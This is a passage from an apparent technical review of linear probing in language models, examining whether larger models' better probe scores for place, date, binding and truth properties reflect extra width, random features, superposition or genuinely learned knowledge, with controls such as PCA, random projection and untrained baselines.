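The last row stays at chance because combining the words in this way discards their order. Extra width can only help a probe read information that is still present.

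Wieting and Kiela also tried widths from 512 to 24,576. Scores mostly rose with width, though a few began to fall at the largest widths. At a width of 24,576, a recurrent network with random weights classified questions with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a trained encoder that they randomly projected to the same width. They recommend comparing any encoder with a random one of equal width.

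For place names, the text of the name limits how well a probe can score using random functions of it. Garg's regression on spelling gives an idea of that limit, with an R² of 0.61 for world places. A better use of the same text might score higher, but 0.61 is far below 0.881, so random functions of the name are unlikely to explain much of the further rise from 0.881 to 0.911. They are a more plausible explanation for New York, where spelling alone predicts location about as well as the probes do.

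A wider model could also compute more functions of the facts it has learned. Suppose two models have both learned which country a place is in and whether it is on the coast, but only the wider one has a component for "on the coast of Chile". A linear probe would locate Chilean ports more accurately from the wider model's hidden state, although both models have learned the same facts.

A nonlinear probe can compute such combinations itself, so it should narrow the gap between the models. With Gurnee and Tegmark's neural network probe, the gap for world places hardly changed (0.029 instead of 0.030). Missing combinations therefore don't seem to account for much of the gap, although a probe with 256 neurons can compute only some of them.

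### Fitting any labels at all

For yes-or-no properties, a linear probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of n points such a boundary can reproduce in d dimensions. For boundaries through the origin, and for points in general position (no chance alignments, so that any d of them span the whole space), the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

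where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share that the boundary can reproduce, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

When n is no larger than d, that probability is 1, so a linear classifier can fit every possible labelling. At n = 2d it is exactly one half, and it changes abruptly around that point. For 500 points, a linear boundary can reproduce only about four labellings in a million in 200 dimensions, but all except about four in a million in 300 dimensions.

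Ravulapalli and Chadha's harder binding test on Pythia-1.4B is far beyond this point, with 2,048 dimensions and 500 training examples (20 for each of 25 tasks). A probe of this size can separate its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the property. Even Pythia-70M, with a width of 512, could fit any labelling of 500 examples, so at that sample size the ability to fit training labels cannot explain a difference between Pythia models.

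Cover's result concerns only the training examples. Many boundaries separate them equally well, and accuracy on new examples depends on which one the fitting procedure finds. If the labels are random, accuracy on entirely new examples stays at chance at any width. Memorising raises test accuracy only when the test set shares something with the training set, such as the same words or buildings from the same airport. A wider probe can then memorise more and score higher on the test set.

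### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks, such as the fixed random word labels that Hewitt and Liang used, measure this kind of memorisation. A probe can learn a word's label only by seeing that word in training, so its maximum score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the probe with one hidden layer. They then restricted the linear probe so that its 45 outputs depended on ten weighted sums of the hidden state. Control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.0%, but real accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%, so the probe had needed little of its capacity for the real task. If control accuracy is higher for a wide model than for a narrow one, some of the wide model's advantage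 on the real task may come from memorisation by the probe.

However, a control task with random labels does not measure how much random functions help a probe predict new items. A component that responds to "New York" helps the probe locate new places because places with those words in their names tend to be close together. Random labels have no such regularity, so the component can help the probe memorise old items but not predict new ones. Widening an untrained network could therefore raise the real score more than the control score, which would increase selectivity.

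Hewitt and Liang's results include an example of high selectivity in an untrained network. They ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. The control task thus shows that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network, but 20.6 is still far above zero.

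This control is even less informative for lists of distinct place names, because no probe, however wide, can predict random coordinates for new names. A useful version would have to assign the random coordinates according to something that recurs across names, such as the last word. Braun gives each item a random label only to find mistakes in the procedure, because any score above chance on held-out items must come from a leak.

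In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) distinguish three ways the facts of the world affect a probe's score: through the text that trains the language model, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that score it. A baseline has to isolate the effect through the text, because only that effect concerns what the model has learned. This would involve training a second model on text from a world with different facts, then probing both models for the original facts.

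For a map of the world, the second model would have the same width but be trained on text that places the cities elsewhere. Random functions of the names would help the probe about equally in both models, so the difference in scores would reflect learned geography. Because training a second large model is very expensive, Jin and Rinard give conditions under which changing the probe's labels is enough. Broadly, the alternative labels must be at least as easy to recover as the real ones, which rules out random coordinates. An untrained model of the same width is a cheaper, rougher substitute for the second model, since it has the random functions but no learned map.

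### Room for more features

Extra width can also improve the model's own representation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the theory of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property such as "is in Chile". Each feature j has a value fⱼ and a direction wⱼ, and the hidden state is the sum of the directions multiplied by their values. A probe that reads feature i along a direction vᵢ gets

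(vᵢ · wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk, which appears because more than d directions cannot all be at right angles in d dimensions.

For N features with directions of length 1 in a hidden state of width d, the squared overlaps between different features must add up to at least N(N − d)/d. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), which is close to 1/d when N is much larger than d. With 100,000 features, this minimum is 0.00023 at a width of 4,096 and 0.00011 at 8,192. A probe that reads along a feature's own direction also picks up cross-talk from other active features. If 100 others are active at the same strength with random signs, and their average squared overlap with the feature is at this minimum, the cross-talk has a variance of about 0.023 times the squared signal in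 the narrower model and 0.011 times in the wider one. A probe can reduce the cross-talk by reading along a direction that avoids the overlaps that add the most to it.

Linear probes are especially sensitive to this crowding. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read every combination of k active features needs a hidden state whose width grows almost as fast as k², while a decoder that searches for a small set of active features needs a width roughly proportional to k. In their simplest example, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. If both are rarely active, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers them almost perfectly, but a linear one never exceeds an R² of 0.5. A narrow model may therefore contain a place's location in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

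Trained networks show some of the expected pattern. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models. A model's output matrix has one row per token and turns the last hidden state into predictions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. Because these rows represent tokens, the result is only indirect evidence about features such as latitude in the middle layers.

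*Everyone Was Right* (2026) examined hidden layers directly, but in small networks. Wider layers represented the effects of individual items and of their classes along more separate directions. They also encoded more of the interaction between the two, which is the part of their combined effect that adding the two separate effects leaves out, as in the New York example.

Less cross-talk improves the model itself, because its later layers also read the hidden state through linear maps, but it does not require the model to know more geography. Comparing trained and untrained models of the same width can separate this benefit from that of random functions, because an untrained network has no learned latitude feature to protect from cross-talk. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of less cross-talk from that of better knowledge. Cutting every model's hidden states to the same number of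 components, such as 300, equalises the number of probe weights, but a model trained at a width of 8,192 may keep some of its advantage because it learned its features with more room to keep them apart.

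## Experiments that hold width fixed

Godey and colleagues joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. Scores fell slightly for every model they tested, and they concluded that dimensionality alone did not explain the better maps from larger models.

The check could hardly have come out otherwise. A ridge probe on the doubled vector has one set of weights, u, for the hidden state h and another, v, for the copy. It predicts

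u·h + v·h = (u + v)·h

so the prediction depends only on the sum w = u + v. The penalty also depends on how w is divided between the two sets:

λ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (λ/2)‖u − v‖²

Setting u equal to v removes the last term without changing any prediction, which leaves ridge regression on the original hidden states with a penalty of λ/2. If λ were tuned separately for the original and doubled vectors, the two probes would make identical predictions, because the best λ for the doubled vector is twice the best λ for the original. The slight drop therefore comes from the weaker penalty, since λ/2 worked slightly worse than the full λ used by Godey and colleagues.

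The check rules out the idea that a regression predicts better merely because it has more columns, but a wider model could still help by supplying new functions of the name. To test that, one could add new functions without adding new facts by passing a small model's hidden state h through a random nonlinear layer with thousands of components of the form max(0, r·h), each with its own random vector r.

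The closest existing test is Gurnee and Tegmark's neural network probe, which learns 256 such functions. Using it barely changed the accuracy gap between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B on world places.

### Three hundred components each

Another approach is to shorten the hidden states with principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the training hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping the first k directions turns every hidden state into k numbers, so the probes for all models have the same number of weights. The method doesn't use the coordinates or dates to choose the directions.

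Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the top k principal components of activations from the three Llama-2 models, to test how much the probes relied on memorisation. As k increased, rank correlation rose much faster than R². They inferred that location and date account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, but that the probe needs more components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. The first several components mostly separated types of entry, so a handful was not enough. The three models were trained on the same amount of text, but the paper did not discuss whether probes on the larger ones are still more accurate at a given k.

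*World Properties without World Models* reports scores for two models at k = 300, with the components computed from the training names only.

| Property | Pythia-2.8B, full width | Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | Llama-2-7B, full width | Llama-2-7B, 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Year of death | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

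At full width, the Llama-2 probe has 60% more weights than the Pythia probe (4,096 against 2,560). When both probes have the same number of weights, the gap between the models stays at 0.12 for latitude and 0.09 for longitude, and rises from 0.08 to 0.09 for year of death. The reduced probes can also memorise little of their training data, since there are roughly a hundred training places for each weight. The number of probe weights therefore explains almost none of the difference between these two models.

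The result does not show that model size caused the difference, because Llama-2-7B was also trained on nearly seven times as much text. Using 300 principal components also does not remove every effect of width. Each one is a weighted sum of all the original dimensions, so 300 of them can combine information that a wider model spreads over thousands. *State of Mind* (2026) illustrates this in a model of brain activity with a 2,048-dimensional internal state. On one of its measures, a linear probe scored 4.0% with the top 32 principal components and 1.5% with 32 random dimensions. About 100 principal components were enough for 90% of the full score.

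Using the same number of components (k) for every model can also put the wider model at a disadvantage. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed several models for whether a short passage expresses ambition. At layer 15, Llama-3-8B scored 91% and Qwen2.5-0.5B 89% at full width, but with 80 components Llama-3-8B scored 80% and Qwen2.5-0.5B 82%. Eighty components are 2% of Llama-3-8B's width and 9% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's. At the final layer, Llama-3-8B scored three points higher both at full width and with 80 components. The reversal at layer 15 may have little to do with size, because the models come from different families and that layer is 47% of the way through Llama-3-8B but 63% of the way through Qwen2.5-0.5B.

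Using fewer components can even improve accuracy. In layer 1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ambition probe scored 74% with 80 components and 69% with all 896, so useless width lowered accuracy even with about 8,300 training examples.

### Before the first layer

A model's input embeddings have the same width as its later hidden states, but no layer has processed them yet. If width alone gave Llama-2-7B its lead over Pythia-2.8B, some of that lead should already appear in the embeddings. The table compares R² for both models with R² for GloVe, a set of static word embeddings.

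| Input to the probe | Components | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name's words | 300 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B, last token | 2,560 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token | 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average over tokens | 2,560 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, average over tokens | 4,096 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

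At the input embeddings, Llama-2-7B has almost no lead over the narrower Pythia-2.8B. Its vectors are almost 14 times as long as GloVe's but improve the latitude score by a few hundredths at most. Llama-2-7B's latitude score then rises from 0.49 to 0.88 across its layers, although its width stays fixed at 4,096 components. Pythia-2.8B's score rises only to 0.76, so the difference between the two models arises in their layers.

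The last-token rows are a weak test of width, though. Names that share a final token start with the same vector, so a probe can at best learn one position for each final token. Once the vectors are long enough for that, adding more components cannot improve the probe's accuracy.

Averaging the vectors over all the tokens avoids this problem, but a linear probe on the average can only add separate contributions from "New" and "York", however long the vectors are. The input layer can therefore show that giving the probe extra weights does little, but it provides no extra nonlinear functions at any width.

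### Models of equal width

Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, so they need no reduction. They differ mainly in depth (16 and 24 layers), which makes them the cleanest pair in the suite for testing whether size improves probe accuracy at a fixed width.

Gurnee and Tegmark probed both models on all six datasets. They plotted the results by layer and described the trend across the whole family, but they did not discuss this pair separately or report numerical scores for it.

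Exact scores for Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B would not settle much. Excluding embeddings, Pythia-1.4B has 1.5 times as many parameters as Pythia-1B, or about 0.6 of a doubling. World-place R² rises by roughly 0.009 per doubling between Llama-2-7B and 70B. At that rate, the two Pythia models would differ by about 0.005. The curve is probably steeper at smaller sizes, but a difference of this order is hard to distinguish from noise in a single test set.

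In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test of six entity-state bindings, eight more layers at the same width changed probe scores by at most 0.06.

A fairly good map evidently doesn't require a wide hidden state, since BERT-Large matched Pythia-1B with one half as wide.

### Untrained models

If probe accuracy also rises with size in untrained versions of the models in a family, part of the rise comes from random functions of the text rather than from anything the models learned. Brain researchers face the same problem and have made the most thorough use of untrained models as a control.

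Some researchers fit a regression from a language model's hidden states to people's brain activity or reading times for the same text. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) found that larger models could improve predictions of brain scans by 15% over smaller ones. Larger models also give the regression more input features, which can improve or worsen its predictions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that the gains levelled off for LLaMA-33B and OPT-175B, and that the researchers who observed this attributed it to overfitting from the larger hidden states.

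Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, compared trained and untrained Pythia models with widths from 512 to 5,120. They fitted regressions at four relative depths to one dataset of self-paced reading times, two of eye movements and two of fMRI brain scans. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models predicted the human data better than smaller ones at every depth.

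Trained models did better still, but their lead over the untrained ones shrank with size. The decline was significant in 14 of 20 comparisons, and on three datasets the lead disappeared at a few billion parameters. Ridge regression gave the same pattern as unpenalized regression. Lin and colleagues attribute the untrained models' success to reservoir computing, in which a random network mixes recent words in many nonlinear ways and a regression picks out the useful mixtures. Wieting and Kiela's random functions of word vectors work on the same principle.

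However, subtracting the untrained score can overcorrect, because a higher untrained score leaves less variance for training to explain. Suppose untrained networks with widths of 4,096 and 8,192 reached an R² of 0.40 and 0.45 on world places. The scores of 0.881 and 0.911 for Llama-2-7B and 70B would exceed these by 0.48 and 0.46, so training would appear to add less to the larger model. If the gains were instead divided by the variance the untrained networks left unexplained, as Garg did when comparing probes with spelling, they would be 0.80 and 0.84, and training would appear to add more to the larger model.

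This problem is probably smaller in the human data, where nearly all the scores that Lin and colleagues could compare with a noise ceiling were below it. A better analysis for either kind of data would fit one regression to the untrained hidden states and another to the trained and untrained states together. The difference between the two regressions' scores would measure what the trained states add, without double-counting information that both sets of states contain.

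Other controls in the brain literature give different answers. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in epilepsy patients who listened to a podcast. They reduced the hidden states of every model to the same number of principal components. Predictions of the neural recordings became much worse overall but still improved with the logarithm of model size. By contrast, Lin and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues picked a fixed number of units from each network and found no trend with size.

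The evidence on untrained models is also inconsistent. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that untrained models predict brain activity very poorly, and that trained models match the brain better as size increases across eight Pythia models. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brain scans remain after dimensionality reduction, but this result concerns whether the correlations exist, not how they change with size.

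In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) review 25 fMRI studies and conclude that alignment tends to rise with scale. They treat the result from Lin and colleagues as a challenge to that view. The results conflict partly because the methods differ. Using the same number of principal components for each model equalises the number of regression weights, while comparing against an untrained model also accounts for what random functions can contribute, so a trend that remains after the first adjustment may disappear after the second.

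An untrained model can get less information from place names because it has only their spelling. Its probe score could rise with width to roughly Garg's floor for world places, but not much higher. For New York, where that floor is as high as the best probe score, the trained models' lead could disappear, as it did in the human data.

The closest thing to this control for entity state is Li and colleagues' comparison of BART and T5 with models without pretraining, but it covers only one size of each model. Nobody seems to have published untrained baselines at several widths for places, dates or bindings.

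### Random projection and description length

Random projection also gives every model's probe the same number of inputs. It multiplies each hidden state by a fixed random matrix with k rows, producing k numbers that are each a random weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Unlike principal components, these sums are not chosen to follow the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

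Randomly projecting hidden states down to a fixed width discards more of the variance in wider models. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) examined ten language models with widths from 768 to 5,120. A random projection from width d to width k kept a share of the variance between hidden states that was within 0.0021 of k/d. At k = 512, a projection would keep all the variance in Pythia-70M, whose width is 512, but only a tenth of it in Pythia-12B. If the larger model still leads after projection, that is therefore strong evidence that its advantage does not depend on extra probe weights, but a lead could also disappear because the projection discarded too much of the wider state.

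The loss from projecting features to k dimensions depends on how small k is. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) predicted brain responses from vision models and used projections to 30,000 dimensions in its scaling analyses. Scores were almost the same as with the full features, but they fell when k was much lower. Feature vectors from vision models can be longer than 30,000 dimensions, but that number is several times the width of any Pythia or Llama-2 model. A useful common k for those families would have to be in the hundreds.

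*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probed five language models for judgements such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally. Probes on the full hidden states generally did better than probes on the same states projected to 64 dimensions. The paper used the projection to check each model's probe, not to compare model sizes. No one seems to have compared model sizes this way for coordinates, dates or entity state.

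Description length addresses the problem without changing the hidden states. Ferreira and colleagues suggest it as a possible addition to their probing software. Description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, fits a probe to that block, and uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. After each block, the sender refits the probe to all the labels sent so far. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives it, so confident mistakes add many more bits than confident correct predictions.

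A wide probe that does well only after thousands of examples would have a long code, even if its final score were excellent. Description length therefore reflects some of the complexity that an ordinary test score leaves out. It would not remove the contribution of random functions, because any function that helps predict new labels also shortens the code. For latitude, the probe would have to output a probability distribution instead of a single number. No published study seems to have applied this measure to space, time or entity state across model sizes either.

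### A more decisive comparison

The Pythia family would allow most of these controls in a single experiment, because its makers released the untrained weights along with the trained ones. One could use the existing lists of world places and historical figures, fix the layer at 60% depth, and tune λ separately for every probe. One could then score each trained model at full width, on its first 300 principal components, and on several random projections to 300 dimensions, with the untrained model of the same size as the baseline.

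A further condition would use the random nonlinear layer described earlier to expand the narrower models' hidden states to 5,120 components, the width of Pythia-12B. If their scores then came close to the largest model's, extra functions would explain most of the rise. If the small models stayed well behind and the large ones also kept their lead at 300 components, the larger models would have to represent location better in some other way.

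The same design would help explain the jump in binding accuracy between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, where width doubles. The test texts would need a different template from the training texts, since there is no good evidence that these probes work across templates. If an untrained model scored well above one in six, that would point to a flaw in the test, because a network with random weights has not learned to link each task to its own entity.

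Even this experiment could not separate the effect of what a model knows from the benefit of having learned it at a greater width. Separating the two would require models of the same width and several depths, all trained on the same text. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are the only such pair in their family, and their depths, 16 and 24 layers, are too close to show much.

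## How fast probe error falls with size, and how many labels the probe needs

Most studies of probes and model size report only that scores rise as models grow. Godey and colleagues plotted R² against size without fitting a formula, although their title mentions "scaling laws". Wu and Wei did fit a formula, using up to a million labels per probe. Their probes classify statements as true or false, so the results show how probe accuracy can depend on size but don't establish that relationship for space, time or entity state.

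### Why a rising score seems to flatten

AUROC, like R², cannot exceed 1. If every doubling of model size removes 14% of the remaining error (1 − AUROC), the next doubling raises AUROC by 0.024 for a probe with an error of 0.17, but by less than 0.01 for one with an error of 0.068. A plot of AUROC against model size therefore flattens near the top, and larger models appear to have nearly stopped helping even though each doubling removes the same share of the error.

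Plotting the error on a log scale removes the bend, because equal proportional changes then take up equal distances. If model size is also on a log scale, a constant reduction per doubling gives a straight line, which is a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

In the power law error = A·N^(−α), N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the error falls. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−α). A log scale can mislead because a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 looks as large as one from 0.2 to 0.1, although the first corrects only a tenth as many mistakes.

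### The rate for true and false statements

Wu and Wei built pairs of statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One pair says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). Each false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so the answer alone does not show which statement is false. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and record label, and both famous and obscure subjects. None of the test relations appear in the training set, so the probe has to find something that false statements of different kinds have in common. In two of the test relations, some answers can be guessed from spelling. For example, the given name of Genichi Kawakami is "Gen'ichi".

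Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models from five families, using ten training-set sizes from 32 to a million labels. The last-token probe is the penalised logistic regression described earlier. The other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token and keeps the highest smoothed score. On Qwen2.5-7B, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584.

With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on Qwen2.5-72B. The fitted exponent α is 0.22, which means error falls by about 14% each time model size doubles. All seven models are within 0.012 of the fitted curve. Wu and Wei also tried two formulas that include a minimum error that no increase in model size or labels could remove, but the best-fitting minimum was zero in both.

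| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error multiplied per doubling, CC++ | Error multiplied per doubling, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

At the Qwen3.5 rate for CC++, a model ten times as large has 39% of the smaller model's error, compared with 79% at the Ministral-3 rate.

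Some of the spread comes from families with few sizes. When Wu and Wei refitted the CC++ curve to two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, depending on the pair. With three neighbouring models, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, and with four, from 0.17 to 0.25. OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 could therefore have the same CC++ rate as Qwen2.5, but measured over too narrow a range of sizes. The rates for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than any fit to neighbouring Qwen2.5 models over a similar range, so no single exponent describes all families, even for one task and one probe.

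Error may not follow a smooth curve on other data either. In Cho and colleagues' test of common misconceptions, error was higher on the 8B Llama model than on the 1B and 3B models. The results of Ravulapalli and Chadha's binding probes jump between 410 million and 1 billion parameters and then level off, a pattern no power law would fit well.

### Fewer labels for larger models

A probe with no labels can only guess, so its error starts at 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards E(N), the lowest level the probe can reach on that model, which Wu and Wei call the floor. With D labels, they estimate the error of the CC++ probe as

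E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance error and the error floor that remains after training the probe on D labels. It is 1 with no labels and one half when D equals B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close half the gap. For Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400.

The table gives half-way points fitted separately to each model.

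| Qwen2.5 model | Width | CC++ weights | Labels to half-way, CC++ | Labels to half-way, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 43,008 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 73,728 | 975 | 127 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 245,760 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 243 | 15 |

The CC++ probe needs about 8,200 labels to get half-way on the smallest model and about 240 on the largest. The decline is uneven, and the formula with a single B misses the measured errors by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst. (The last entry in the final column is an extrapolation, because no probe had fewer than 32 labels.)

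The half-way point is also a lower error on a larger model, because the larger model's error floor is lower. So the number of labels needed differs even more between model sizes when the target error is fixed. To reach an error of 0.20, the CC++ probe needed about 310,000 labels on the 0.5B model and 480 on the 72B model. It did not reach an error of 0.10 on any model below 14B, even with a million labels.

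These label counts do not carry over to other data. On GPT-2, which is smaller than any of these models, Cho and colleagues needed only 25 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the value they got with all their labels. They compared each hidden state with the average hidden states for correct and for incorrect answers. Their test questions were the same kind as their training questions.

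### What the label counts say about width

If the extra dimensions of a larger model only gave the probe more weights to fit, the probe should need more labels on larger models. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proved a result of this kind for logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, which the last-token probe uses. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change this method's predictions, because the weights can be rotated in the same way without changing the penalty. The method therefore cannot favour a solution that uses just one dimension, even if only one is informative. Ng showed that, in the worst case, the number of labels such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. In a simulation with one informative dimension and 100 labels, the error rate approached 0.5 as the total number of dimensions rose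 to 1,000.

Cho and colleagues found that extra directions also make a probe worse in a real model. They projected GPT-2's hidden states onto directions chosen for their covariance with the correct/incorrect label. A probe scored 0.76 with three of these directions but 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions added mostly noise.

Within a single model, a larger probe seems to need more labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, the CC++ probe has 28 times as many weights as the last-token probe and needs 2,132 labels to get half-way, compared with 99. The two probes also differ in training method and in the tokens they read. The last-token probe is more accurate at every model size when there are few labels, but CC++ overtakes it when there are many.

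Across models, by contrast, the probe needs fewer labels as width grows. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to 32B, the width grows almost sixfold, while the last-token probe's half-way point falls from 1,788 labels to 63. Extra dimensions without useful content cannot cause this drop, so something about the larger model's hidden states must make true and false statements easier to tell apart.

A wider model's extra functions or reduced cross-talk could lower both the floor on probe error and the number of labels the probe needs. Better knowledge of the facts would also lower both.

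Some of Wu and Wei's comparisons are compatible with useful width playing a role. They predicted each model's error from the other models, once using parameter count and once using width. For truth judgements with the CC++ probe, predictions from width were typically off by a factor of about 1.17, and those from parameter count by about 1.21. Replacing √N with a power of width in the label formula gave almost the same fit.

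The 14B and 32B models in the table have the same width. The last-token probe's half-way point is almost the same for both, and the CC++ probe needs more labels on the 32B model. This is what one would expect if useful width determined how many labels a probe needs. But this is only one pair of models, the half-way points are noisy, and the 32B model reached an error of 0.10 with fewer labels (9,900 compared with 17,000).

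The appendices contain no test that isolates width. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks and did not compare models at a matched number of components. One experiment passes the hidden state through a linear map to 16 dimensions, then through a second linear map to a single score. This does not match the number of components across models, because two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one. The probe can represent exactly the same scores as an ordinary linear probe, with one weight for every component of the hidden state, and it gave nearly the same results.

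With a million labels, replacing the linear probe with a neural network probe with 256 hidden units lowered AUROC by only 0.001 on average over 13 models. This gives no sign that small models encode truth in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

Probes on OLMo-3 at different stages of training give the best evidence that the content of the hidden state matters, because a model's width stays fixed as it trains. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released version. On the 32B model, the error was 0.177 after 15,000 steps, well above that of the finished 7B model. A large hidden state evidently helps only after enough training. These results don't show whether width explains part of a finished 32B model's advantage.

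### Llama-2 in the same terms

For places and dates, the share of variance that the probe leaves unexplained, 1 − R², can take the place of the error. Two model sizes are then enough to calculate an exponent:

α = ln(E_small / E_large) / ln(N_large / N_small)

For Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for world places on Llama-2-7B and 70B, this gives ln(0.119/0.089) / ln(70/7), or about 0.13. The last two columns split the range at the 13B model.

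| Dataset | 1 − R², 7B | 1 − R², 70B | α, 7B to 70B | α, 7B to 13B | α, 13B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.119 | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| USA | 0.201 | 0.136 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| New York City | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Historical figures | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entertainment | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Headlines | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

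Three models are too few to establish a power law, and their results do not point to a consistent one. Under a power law the last two columns would match, but for world places, New York and entertainment they differ by a factor of more than two, and not always in the same direction. Extrapolation magnifies these differences. Halving the remaining unexplained variance for world places would take a model about 240 times as large at the overall exponent, but about 1,800 times as large at the exponent between 13B and 70B.

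Using a fixed number of labels can also exaggerate the benefit of model size. In the formula for truth judgements on Qwen2.5, the floor falls with an exponent of 0.22. If every probe had 20,000 labels, about as many as the headline probes had, the small models would be further above their floors than the large ones, and the apparent exponent between 7B and 70B would be 0.25. With 3,000 labels it would be 0.29. Nobody has measured label curves for places or dates across model sizes, so we don't know how much this affects the Llama-2 figures.

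The exponents for Llama-2 describe 1 − R², a squared error divided by a variance, whereas those for truth judgements describe 1 − AUROC, the chance of ranking a random pair wrongly, so the two sets are not measuring the same thing even though they happen to fall in much the same range. The exponent also depends on the unit of error, even for a single dataset. The typical error in degrees is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so its exponent for world places is 0.06 instead of 0.13.

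The two measures also respond differently to the same improvement. Suppose a probe's output is the true value plus random noise, and each step up in model size halves the noise. For a numerical property, each halving cuts 1 − R² to a quarter of its previous value. For a yes-or-no property with normally distributed noise, two halvings would reduce 1 − AUROC from 0.18 to about 0.03 and then to about 0.0001.

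## What improves with size: sorting into groups or position on a map

Suppose a probe places Lyon 900 km from its true location using a small model's activations, and 200 km away using a large model's. The large model might encode Lyon's position more accurately. Or it might only encode more clearly that Lyon is in France, with the probe supplying France's position, which it learned from the many French towns in its training data.

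Gurnee and Tegmark take their results as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the world, which become more accurate with scale. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz argues that probes may instead be recovering which group a name belongs to. Towns in one country appear in text alongside the same language, currency and institutions, which reveal the country but little about where in it a town lies. People who died in the same century likewise share events and vocabulary. Barenholtz argues that accurate probes on held-out names do not establish that language models have maps, but he does not claim that they lack them.

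### What knowing the country is worth

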